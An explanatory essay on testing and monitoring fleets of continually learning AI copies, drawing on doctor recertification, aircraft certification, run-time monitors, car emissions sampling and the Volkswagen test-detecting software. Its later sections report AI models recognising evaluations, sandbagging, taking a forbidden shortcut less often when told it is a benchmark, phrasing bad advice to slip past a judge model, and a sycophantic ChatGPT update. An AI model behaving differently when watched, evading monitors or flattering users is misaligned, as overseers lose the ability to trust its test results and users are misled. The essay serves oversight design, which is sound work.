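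The formula assumes that every copy has the same constant risk, that the risk within one interval is small, and that replacements are sound. It ignores false alarms, which would replace good copies and erase what they had learned. It also assumes that an unsafe copy missed by one test has the same chance of being caught by the next, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose that a fifth of the unsafe copies have a fault the test can't detect, perhaps because they behave well whenever a request looks like a test, and that the test catches all the others. It still catches 80% of newly unsafe copies, but ten copies a month become unsafe and are never caught. After a year there are about 120 of them, whether the operator tests monthly or weekly, and only a different kind of test would find them.

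### Where the comparison with doctors fails

Doctors can go five or ten years between recertifications only because they change slowly. Most physician assistants who had been proficient were still proficient six years later, even in the subjects they used least. By contrast, the customer-service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds passed a safety check, but its behavior broke down within the next ten rounds of conversation.

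Examiners can also leave a great deal untested because doctors share a human nature. They don't check whether learning a new operation has made a surgeon willing to help with crimes. It is reasonable to check language models for similar changes, because some models trained to write insecure code went on to give harmful answers about unrelated matters. A recertification exam for copies would therefore have to cover much more than how well they do their job.

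Examinations are only one check on doctors. Colleagues see their work, patients can sue them, and regulators in the United States and Canada investigate every written complaint. Most states and provinces require hospitals to report professional misconduct. Tamblyn and colleagues describe responses that range from advice and warnings to loss of the licence. In their study, none of the 696 valid complaints led to immediate loss of the licence, and about 10% led to a recommendation for training, counselling or discipline. Because these checks operate between examinations, a doctor who becomes dangerous may be noticed before the next one.

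Copies are in some ways easier to examine than doctors, because an operator can test a duplicate. The operator could also review a copy's real work, as British revalidation does for doctors, using its logs, complaints and feedback from the people around it. But complaints would reveal only the faults that users dislike, and few employees would report an assistant for being too willing to do what they ask.

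## Pilots, aircraft and flight software that learns

Airlines fly thousands of aircraft built to the same few designs, much as the employers in the running example use 10,000 copies of one assistant. Aviation regulators approve the design first and then each aircraft, because approval of a design doesn't prove that every aircraft built to it is still safe. They have separate rules for pilots, who return to the simulator every few months, and for flight software, which may change only from one examined version to the next. No regulator yet has a settled way to approve software that keeps learning in flight.

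### One certificate for the design, another for each aircraft

A type certificate covers an aircraft design. To get one, the manufacturer has to show through analysis, ground tests and test flights that the design meets the standards of a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft, and the FAA issues it if the aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. An aircraft is no longer airworthy if it corrodes or its owner alters it without approval, but the type certificate remains valid.

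A pre-deployment evaluation corresponds to the type certificate. The 10,000 assistants have no equivalent of the airworthiness certificate, so each of them works with only its design approved.

In the United States, a standard airworthiness certificate has no expiry date, but it is valid only while the owner keeps up the required maintenance. A small private aeroplane typically needs an inspection every 12 months, and also every 100 flying hours if it carries passengers for hire. Airlines follow a continuing programme that ranges from quick checks between flights to a heavy inspection every few years, when mechanics take much of the aircraft apart. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Final Rule Opens New Inspection Options for Single-Engine Turbines*, reports that from January 2027 owners of single-engine turbine aeroplanes may use an inspection programme designed by the manufacturer or design their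 own.

Counting flying hours makes sense because many parts wear out with use. The assistants' operator could similarly schedule tests by how much each copy has learned, since a copy in a busy office may write more notes in a week than another does in a year.

Scheduled inspections can't catch everything in time. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out in flight from an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 that was about two months old. US accident investigators later found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. The day after the accident, before that finding, the FAA ordered airlines to ground about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until they had been inspected. Airlines then found loose bolts on other aircraft.

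The order was an airworthiness directive. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or part and the same condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. A directive says what owners must inspect, repair or change, and by when. It is illegal to fly an affected aircraft that doesn't comply, so a fault found in one aircraft can lead to legal requirements for every aircraft of that type.

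A similar rule would be useful for AI copies. If one customer-service copy learned to grant unreasonable refunds, a directive could require every operator to check whether their copies had learned to do the same. With storage-based learning, operators could search the notes. With weight-based learning, they may have nothing comparable to inspect and would have to test each copy's behaviour. It would also be harder to decide which copies the directive should cover. Aircraft of one type share their design and often their factory, but a copy's fault may come from the snapshot that all copies share or from something that happened in one office.

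### How the 737 MAX review changed the view of small changes

Manufacturers usually modify existing aircraft designs rather than start new ones. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and it approved the 737 MAX fifty years later as a change to that certificate. Under the rules for changed products, a manufacturer must show that the changes and the areas they affect meet current standards, with some exceptions. Other parts may meet older standards. This saves a great deal of work, and without it manufacturers might put off improvements that would make old designs safer.

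Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved a piece of software called MCAS. The steps that made it dangerous were individually modest:

1. Boeing fitted larger engines, mounted further forward. At steep nose-up angles these tended to push the nose up further.
2. It added MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose back down. At first this was for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and the movement was about 0.6 degrees.
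3. During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail surface has to move more to have the same effect. The limit rose to 2.5 degrees for each activation.
4. MCAS took its reading of the aircraft's angle from one sensor at a time. With a faulty sensor, it could push the nose down, stop when the pilot corrected it, and start again five seconds later.
5. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and respond. In the accidents, the same faulty reading also set off several other warnings.

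The FAA set up an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, with experts from NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its October 2019 report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, concluded that the certification process for changed products had worked for separate changes but had not adequately addressed their cumulative effects, how systems work together, or how pilots respond. The certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The panel recommended that regulators require every change to be assessed for its effects on the whole aircraft.

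Here each part could look acceptable while the combination was deadly. A developer who re-tests an assistant only on what it has newly learned risks missing the same kind of failure. Bio-creep is different, because there one score falls a little with each update.

The regulator also can't examine everything itself. Approved design organisations take certain certification decisions themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) provides criteria for choosing which of a manufacturer's other demonstrations the European regulator will verify, and how thoroughly. Sampling evidence this way works only if the manufacturer's documents show the regulator which changes deserve attention. For MCAS, the panel found that the FAA hadn't been sufficiently aware of what the function did.

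The 737 MAX also shows that a directive covering every aircraft in a fleet helps only if its remedy is right. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued a directive that told pilots how to respond to the fault. The second crash came four months later. The directive that let the aircraft fly again in November 2020 required new software that compares two sensors and normally activates only once per event.

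### Pilots go back to the simulator

Airline pilots keep their licences but have to keep proving that they can fly. Under the standard rules, the main checks are these:

| Check | US captain | EU airline pilot | What the examiner watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator check | Every 12 months, with another check or simulator training about halfway between | Every 6 months | Emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off or a landing with one engine out |
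| Line check | Every 12 months | Every 12 months | An ordinary flight on an airline route |

US first officers take a simulator check at least once every two years, with another check or simulator training in between. Many large airlines have approval for programmes with different schedules.

In a simulator, an examiner can test how a pilot responds to emergencies such as an engine failure without risking anyone's life or waiting for a rare event to happen. A line check shows how the pilot handles normal work, including following procedures and cooperating with the other pilot. An AI operator would likewise need both to test a duplicate of a copy and to review the copy's real work, because the two checks would find different things.

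Under the US rules, an examiner may give a pilot extra training during the check and let the pilot repeat the manoeuvre. A pilot who still fails can't fly for the airline in that position until passing a new check. This consequence is immediate, whereas ABIM's doctors can wait years for a decision.

To test whether pilots' skills fade, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and serious trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

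A larger experiment suggests that handling skills fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Both studies link skill to practice, but neither tested the same pilots repeatedly over several years, so they don't show how fast any one pilot's skills decline.

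In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall, first in the way they had practised and then unexpectedly. The pilots handled the familiar versions well, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied much more between pilots. A check whose contents pilots know in advance may therefore make them look better and more alike than they would be in a real emergency.

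European regulators have tried to address this through evidence-based training, which is meant to help crews recognise and manage unexpected situations. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes it in an opinion as designed to increase learning and minimise formal checking. That works for pilots because one session can both train and examine them, but testers of AI copies have reason to switch learning off during a test.

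### Software that has finished learning, and software that hasn't

One principle of the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, because talk of an AI copilot blurs who is responsible for safety. The designer has to answer for the software, as for any other equipment on the aircraft. The roadmap therefore rejects approving a system that flies an aircraft as if it were a pilot, with a licence and regular checks.

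Engineers normally justify flight software by tracing requirements from what the aircraft must do, to what each system must do, and down to the code, so that an examiner can find out why any part is there. The rigor required depends on what a failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). A neural network can't be justified this way, because nobody can trace one of its thousands of weights to a requirement. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing as part of the answer and accepts that existing software guidance is not enough.

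That difficulty arises even when the network never changes. The FAA's (2024) roadmap calls such a network "learned AI" and distinguishes it from "learning AI", which continues to adapt in operation. The designer of a learned AI can retrain the network on data from flights and issue an update, but each version has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often updates can come out. Under this rule, Cursor would find it hard to keep releasing a new version of Composer every few hours.

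The FAA concludes that the safety case for learning AI has to cover the learning itself, because it isn't possible to approve each version. This is close to certifying the update rule *U* instead of the starting state *z*₀. The agency considers this a research topic and warns that a system may become less safe than it originally was by learning something inaccurate or something that doesn't generalise. It adds that such systems may need new regulations, for instance on active monitoring or recurrent certification. Recurrent certification would bring back something like the pilot's regular check, though the designer would remain responsible.

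EASA has written more detailed guidance, but mostly for software that has finished learning. The second issue of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, sets out what EASA calls learning assurance, which assumes a model that no longer changes. It consists of planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well enough on new data. Developers have to keep the test data separate from the training data, then verify both the trained model and the version that will run on the aircraft.

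The guidance restricts even fixed models. EASA will at first limit networks trained on labelled examples to level C or below, which rules out functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. For networks that find patterns in unlabelled data, the limit is level D.

An international committee is writing a common technical standard for SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, and EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment. In an August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee said that the first issue would cover only non-adaptive models trained on labelled examples, again up to level C. It excludes online learning to limit risk. Once a model is in use, the committee treats it as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This scheme has no category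 for a network that was correct when it was qualified but has since learned something new.

None of this was final by late 2026. The committee had aimed to publish in June, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments on the proposal had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal, still to come, will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

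EASA (2026) released a draft of the next concept paper in June 2026, widening its scope to include reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. EUROCAE plans its own analysis of reinforcement learning for mid-2027. A developer can finish the training in a simulator and freeze the result, so including reinforcement learning needn't mean approving systems that learn in flight. For systems already in service, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how the operator will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour.

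### A neural network that learned in an F-15

In the 2000s, NASA flew a heavily modified F-15 with a neural network that learned during flight, long before regulators had rules for such systems. Engineers at what was then the Dryden Flight Research Center in California wanted to know whether a control system could adapt to sudden damage, such as a jammed control surface, quickly enough to help the pilot keep flying.

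The network had a narrow job. It didn't choose where to fly or take over from the pilot. In the second version of the system, it worked like this:

1. The pilot moved the stick, and a reference model calculated how a healthy aircraft should respond in roll, pitch and yaw.
2. A conventional calculation worked out which movements of the control surfaces ought to produce that response.
3. Sensors measured how the aircraft actually responded. Any difference from the reference model was the error.
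4. The network used the error to adjust its weights and added a correction to the commands.

In simplified form, each weight *w* changed according to the rule

d*w*/d*t* = −*G*(*eb* + *L*|*e*|*w*)

Here *e* is the error, *b* is the input that the weight multiplies, and *G* sets the speed of learning. The first term changes the weight to reduce the error. The second pulls the weight back towards zero, with a strength that is set by *L* and increases with the size of the weight. When there is no error, the weight doesn't change. The learning rule therefore discouraged large departures from the starting point, though this alone didn't guarantee safe flight.

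The engineers added several limits outside the network. They flew the tests only within a restricted range of speeds and altitudes. A limiter kept a moving window around the network's output. If the output changed too quickly to stay inside the window, the limiter held it back and started a counter. If this went on too long, the research system switched off. It also switched off if the aircraft exceeded set limits, and the pilot could disengage it at any time. In each case, control returned to the F-15's conventional system, which did not learn.

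The engineers tested the network by simulating damage. In one set of flights, software held one of the two movable tail surfaces, called stabilators, in a fixed position. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure* that the aircraft's response in pitch generally improved when the network was learning. But in roll there was a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections get out of step with the aircraft and make the swings worse.

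A follow-up by Burken, Hanson and colleagues (2009), *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws for a Modified F-15 Aircraft*, reaches a similar conclusion about the earlier flights. The network had shown promise when the simulated damage made the aircraft less stable, but had helped little or not at all with failed control surfaces. The engineers redesigned it, and in new flights the revised version handled those failures better than both the earlier network and a controller that didn't adapt.

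The network sometimes helped and sometimes caused problems, but NASA could still fly it because the safety of the flights didn't depend on how well it learned. The tests were safer than a real emergency, though, because the research software only simulated the jammed stabilator, so switching that software off also removed the jam. With a real jam, the conventional system would have taken over an aircraft it wasn't designed to fly.

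### Trusting the monitor instead of the learner

Engineers call this general arrangement run-time assurance. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify flies the aircraft. A simple monitor tracks the aircraft's state, and if the aircraft is about to reach a state it couldn't recover from, a switch transfers control to a simple backup. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup to a high standard, which is feasible because these parts are simple and don't change. The complex controller may learn anything, as long as it can't alter the other parts.

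The US Air Force uses the same idea to protect pilots from their own mistakes. Since 2014, its F-16s have carried a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level, pulls up and gives control back to the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. Its designers made it wait until nearly the last moment because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting low flying.

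How late a monitor can wait follows from a short calculation. Suppose an aircraft is descending at speed *v*, the switch takes time *τ*, and the backup can then slow the descent at a steady rate *a*. If the aircraft must never go below height *h*₀, the monitor has to act by the time it reaches

*h* = *h*₀ + *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With a minimum height of 100 metres, a speed of 50 metres per second, a one-second delay and a braking rate of 10 metres per second squared, this gives 100 + 50 + 125 = 275 metres. If the switch takes five seconds instead of one, the result is 475 metres.

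Now suppose that damage has halved the backup's braking rate, but the monitor still acts at 275 metres. The aircraft falls 50 metres during the delay and has 225 left, but it needs 250 to stop descending, so it hits the ground. This could happen without any fault in the learner, because the monitor relied on a backup that no longer worked as well as it had in the tests.

The calculation works because height and speed are measurable, the engineers know which combinations are recoverable, and level flight is a safe state that the backup can reach in time. An assistant has these advantages in some of its work.

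In the hospital's billing office, a small program outside the assistant could let the copy pay only approved suppliers, up to $5,000 an invoice and $20,000 a day, and send everything else to a clerk. The limits are numbers, and leaving an invoice unpaid is usually safe. The program can hold a payment before it reaches the bank, so it doesn't have to react as quickly as one in an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air. Since the limits don't depend on what a copy has learned, one well-tested program could protect every billing office that uses the assistant. The copy could still pay false invoices from approved suppliers, so the program would limit these losses to $20,000 a day but not prevent them.

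The security firm's copy is harder to limit, because a monitor can't tell from a program's code whether the client has agreed to a password test. But the firm could run all its password-testing programs on a machine that connects only to addresses its clients have approved. The monitor would then check the address a program connects to instead of judging the intention behind it. Many limits on assistants will probably have to restrict where an action can take effect.

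For other work there may be nothing comparable to measure. If the primary school's copy gives a teacher bad advice about a troubled child, no measurement passes a set limit. The developer could use a second language model to judge the advice, and could keep that model's weights fixed so that its evaluation stayed valid. But the second model would be another complex system whose mistakes nobody can fully predict, and the assistant might learn to phrase bad advice in ways that the second model fails to catch. The second model might still be worth having, but it wouldn't provide the kind of assurance that the simple backup gave the F-15.

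Stopping isn't always safe either. If an assistant is halfway through moving patients' bills to a new system, an abrupt halt could leave some bills in both systems and others in neither. The backup would have to finish the job or undo it, and it could do so only if the developer had planned for that particular job. Developers are less likely to have done this the more freely employers can choose new tasks for the assistant.

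Where a monitor works, its log can help the operator decide which copies to test. If the billing copy hit its payment limits twice in January and 40 times in June, either the office's work or the copy has changed. A log with few or no hits is weaker evidence that a copy has stayed the same, because a copy can change a great deal without reaching a limit.

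## Sampling a fleet: emissions tests on cars in use

When a monitor can't measure anything in an assistant's work, somebody has to test the assistant itself. An operator who can't test all 10,000 copies has to test a sample and infer how the rest behave. European regulators do this with car exhaust. Two cars of one approved type leave the factory nearly identical, but five years later one may have done mostly short winter trips and the other mostly motorway driving. The authorities therefore also test a few cars already on the road.

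### Checks at approval, in the factory and on the road

A manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new type of car in the EU. It submits a representative car for testing, and a national authority approves the whole type if the results are within the emission limits. The tests include a set driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory and a drive on public roads with portable measuring equipment. According to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016), a reason for testing again later is that one road test at approval can't cover the full range of traffic and weather.

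The newest limits, Euro 7, have applied to new types of car since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars a year later, with more time for small manufacturers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025), the manufacturer also has to test newly built cars at set intervals, and the authority audits the factory and runs its own tests. These production checks show whether new cars match the approved type.

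In-service conformity testing covers what happens after that. A car becomes eligible once it has been driven 15,000 km and is at least six months old, and stays eligible until it reaches 200,000 km or ten years, whichever comes first. Testers group cars with similar engines and exhaust systems into families. Checks are mandatory for any family with EU sales of at least 5,000 cars a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1764* (2026) adds checks on how well electric car batteries last.

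### How three to ten cars decide for a family

Nearly all cars old enough to be tested today have approval under the earlier Euro 6 rules. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Regulation amending Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2022) sets out the procedure for them, in a draft of the amendment that became the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023). Testers start with three cars and add more, up to ten, until the count of cars over the limit settles the matter. For types approved since 2020, some of the thresholds are:

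| Cars tested so far | The sample passes if this many are over the limit | The sample fails if this many are over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 or 1 | 4 or more |
| 7 | Up to 2 | 5 or more |
| 10 | Up to 5 | 6 or more |

Very dirty cars count for more, so the sample fails immediately if two cars emit at least 1.3 times the limit or one emits at least 2.5 times the limit.

When a sample fails, the authority has up to 60 working days to investigate whether the family breaks the rules. If it finds that the family does, the manufacturer must propose a remedy for every car in the family that is likely to have the same defect, and governments must ensure that at least 90% of those cars get it within two years. If the authority rejects the manufacturer's plan twice, it can withdraw the type approval.

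These samples are tiny, and a family with half its cars slightly over the limit would still pass about 55% of the time. If three cars pass, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 63% of the family is over the limit. The equivalent procedure for truck and bus engines has similar odds. According to DieselNet's *EU*, that procedure was designed so that a group with 20% defective engines passes 90% of the time and a group with 60% defective engines passes 10% of the time.

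Sampling is adequate for finding a bad design or a part that wears out early, because most cars in the family will have the same fault. It would be a poor way to find the one AI copy in a hundred that had learned something dangerous.

### The Volkswagen diesels

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of three diesel cars sold in the United States. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work. The researchers used portable equipment to measure the cars' emissions as they drove through Californian cities, on motorways and in the hills. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had met the standard when tested on rollers in a laboratory.

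Regulators spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation. The company first blamed technical problems and offered a software update, which didn't solve the problem. In September 2015 it admitted that the cars contained software designed to recognise a test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. The car ran its emission controls fully when these matched the official test but cut them back on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. The software was in nearly half a million cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

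The researchers needed only two Volkswagens because the cars shared the same software, so a road test of any one of them would have revealed the problem. But a regulator could have tested 10,000 of them on rollers and passed every one, because a larger sample accounts for differences between cars but not for differences between the test and the road.

Euro 7 includes checks for this kind of software. According to the European Commission, authorities screening cars should look for any that detect test conditions and change their emission control in ways the manufacturer hasn't documented. They should vary their methods and judge the results against special thresholds instead of the ordinary limits. Many newer Euro 6 cars must also signal through the diagnostic port when they have left their normal emission programme, so a tester can see which programme produced a result.

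### AI models that recognise evaluations

A language model can learn to detect tests during training, so no engineer has to write such software for it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways it can spoil a test. A model may sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or it may act more cooperatively than it otherwise would. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

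Awareness of a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In an example from November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%, so a tester who had announced the test would have recorded only about a fifth of the cheating. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with a rate of 57% without it and 53% with it.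 The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. They studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do, and compared its decisions in tests with similar ones in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. Stating the correct purpose and stating an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions, and the gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

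A model that recognises a test may look safer in it, or it may misjudge what the testers want and look worse. Either way, the result is a poor guide to real use, and an operator who replaced every copy that failed might discard good ones.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats evaluation awareness as part of the question of external validity, which is whether a result on a fixed test holds outside that test. The company combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits that search for misbehaviour. It acknowledges that each method has shortcomings.

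Good results can be a reason for suspicion. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, saw an OpenAI model reason about its evaluation environment. METR warned that it could become more worried if later models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models may have learned to evade detection.

Like the car screeners, an operator could look for a change between conditions. It would give a duplicate of a copy the same request twice, once in an obvious test and once among ordinary requests from that copy's workplace, and compare the answers. Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests also varying the apparent purpose of the test, since merely mentioning an evaluation may not change the answers. If the original snapshot could already recognise tests, all 10,000 copies probably can too, and a careful comparison on a few of them would reveal more than the standard test on thousands.

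### What 300 passes can show

Suppose the test is sound and the operator picks 300 of the 10,000 copies at random. All 300 pass. Some of the others may still be unsafe, so the operator wants an upper bound on the share of unsafe copies.

If a share *q* of all copies is unsafe, each randomly chosen copy has a chance of 1 − *q* of being safe, and the chance that all *n* chosen copies are safe is about (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

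(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 0.01

The operator can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the copies, or 100 of them, are unsafe. When all *n* sampled copies pass, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*. The true number of unsafe copies may well be zero, but 300 passes aren't enough to establish it. If one of the 300 had failed, the bound would have been about 1.6%.

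A larger sample lowers the bound:

| Copies tested, all of which pass | Unsafe copies that may remain (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 300 | About 100 |
| 1,000 | About 28 |
| 3,000 | About 8 |
| 9,500 | Fewer than 1 |

The last row applies to an operator worried about a single unsafe copy. The chance that a random sample includes that copy equals the share of copies tested, so a 95% chance takes 9,500 tests. With 300 tests, the chance is 3%.

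An imperfect test weakens all of these figures. If it catches an unsafe copy with probability *s*, the bound becomes roughly 3/(*ns*). A test that catches half of the unsafe copies gives a bound of 2%, or 200 copies, after 300 passes. For the Volkswagens on rollers, *s* was zero, so no number of passes gave any bound. In practice, nobody knows *s*. The operator can estimate it by planting copies known to be unsafe, but planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

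The calculation also assumes that the 300 copies are independent of one another. So far each employer has had one copy. Suppose instead that 1,000 employers have ten each, and that the operator visits 30 workplaces and tests every copy there. Copies in one workplace have similar experiences and may share notes, so if one is unsafe, its neighbours are more likely to be unsafe too. Statisticians measure this with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* copies per workplace, the sample is worth about as much as

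*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent copies. If *ρ* is 0.5, this is 300/5.5, or about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%, which is some 500 copies. The operator would do much better to test one copy in each of 300 workplaces. That costs more if testers have to set up access at each site, but little more if they can do everything remotely.

Any such bound applies only to the day of the test. If another 0.5% of the copies became unsafe each month, as in the example of re-testing, the bound would be about 1.5% a month later. An operator who repeats the test every week will eventually draw a misleadingly clean sample, just as a developer who submits enough bad updates will eventually have one pass.

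### Choosing which copies to test

A purely random sample can include too few copies from a small group that deserves attention. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 copies work at computer security firms, that 20 of those 100 have become unsafe, and that every other copy is safe. A random sample of 300 will contain about three copies from security firms and has only a 46% chance of including any unsafe copies.

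The operator could instead divide the copies by type of experience and draw a random sample from each group, which statisticians call stratified sampling. If it tests 20 copies from security firms and 280 from everywhere else, the chance of including at least one of the 20 unsafe copies rises above 99%. The bound for the other 9,900 copies hardly changes, at about 1.1%. The operator has to report the groups separately or weight them by their share of the fleet, because copies from security firms make up a much larger part of the sample than of the fleet.

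The car rules require a second group of test cars for a family with more than 100,000 registrations a year, and a third for one with more than 200,000. The cars in these extra groups must come from different climates or have different patterns of use. For the assistants, it might be useful to group copies by the kind of work they do, the tools they can use, and how much they have learned since their last test.

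This works only if the operator knows which experiences matter. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* found that losses of skill were concentrated in a minority of learning histories, and it may be impossible to identify in advance which workplaces will produce such histories. The operator can therefore also look for copies that have become unusual for any reason. It could ask every copy the same few hundred inexpensive questions, compare the answers with the snapshot's, and run the full evaluation on the 50 copies that differ most.

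European authorities choose car families in a similar way. They use roadside measurements of passing cars, warranty claims and other signs of trouble to decide which families to test, and they may add some at random. Random selection is important for AI copies because a copy can be unsafe without looking unusual. The operator also has to keep the results for random copies separate from the results for unusual ones. If 300 random copies pass and three of 50 unusual ones fail, the operator can't take 3 in 350 as the fleet's failure rate, because it chose those 50 for looking unusual.

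The operator's sample should include copies that users have misused, because they are still in use and are among the most likely to have learned something harmful. Car testers, by contrast, exclude cars whose owners have raced them, overloaded them, tampered with them or neglected their servicing, because the purpose is to judge the manufacturer's work.

### Pausing learning during the test

Barez and Chan warned that a system may learn to pass its tests without getting safer. Learning during a test also distorts the results. A copy may answer the hundredth question differently because of the first 99, so its score would combine answers from different states of the copy. The 300 tested copies would then differ from the 9,700 untested ones, and their results would no longer reliably represent the rest. If the copies share a memory, the test questions could reach the whole fleet.

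Pausing learning prevents this, but a careless pause can reveal to the copy that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests partly because the steering wheel wasn't turning. An error message when a copy tries to save a note gives it a similar clue.

Testing a duplicate with a temporary notebook is safer. The duplicate can write notes as usual, but the tester restores the original notes before each new question and deletes everything at the end. If the AI learns by updating its weights, the tester would restore those too. To catch faults that appear only over a long conversation, the tester should let the duplicate keep its notes until the conversation ends.

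### When one unsafe copy is too many

Emissions regulators can accept small samples partly because a city's air quality depends on the total emissions from all its cars, and a few dirty ones change it very little. The same reasoning applies to some of the faults an assistant might learn. If each unsafe copy grants $500 a month in unreasonable refunds, an upper bound of 100 unsafe copies limits the loss to $50,000 a month across the fleet. The employers can compare that with the cost of more testing and may reasonably decide to accept the loss.

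Sampling doesn't suit a fault that could do all its harm at once. Suppose each unsafe copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of helping someone shut down a hospital's network. With 100 unsafe copies, the chance of at least one such attack is about 10% a year. Testing 3,000 copies instead of 300 would reduce that chance to about 0.8%, if the test were perfect. A developer who considered even that too high would have to test nearly every copy and repeat the tests as the copies kept learning.

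The operator needs protection against this kind of harm on every copy. It could deny all of them access to hospital networks, require a person to approve certain actions, or switch learning off in the copies that do the most sensitive work. Sampling can still help by showing whether the access controls work. But access controls can't stop a copy from explaining to a user how to make a biological weapon, because the harm is in the answer. If learning could weaken a copy's refusal to do that, finding no problems in a sample of 300 copies would not justify letting the other 9,700 keep learning unchecked.

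## Returning to an audited checkpoint: OpenAI's reversal of a ChatGPT update

When a test or a complaint reveals an unsafe copy, the operator can replace it with an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update caused GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to flatter its users. OpenAI had given everybody the same update, rather than letting separate copies learn different things, so it had only one model to restore. Even so, users had the faulty version for several days.

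### How the flattering update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

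The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the good results and released the update.

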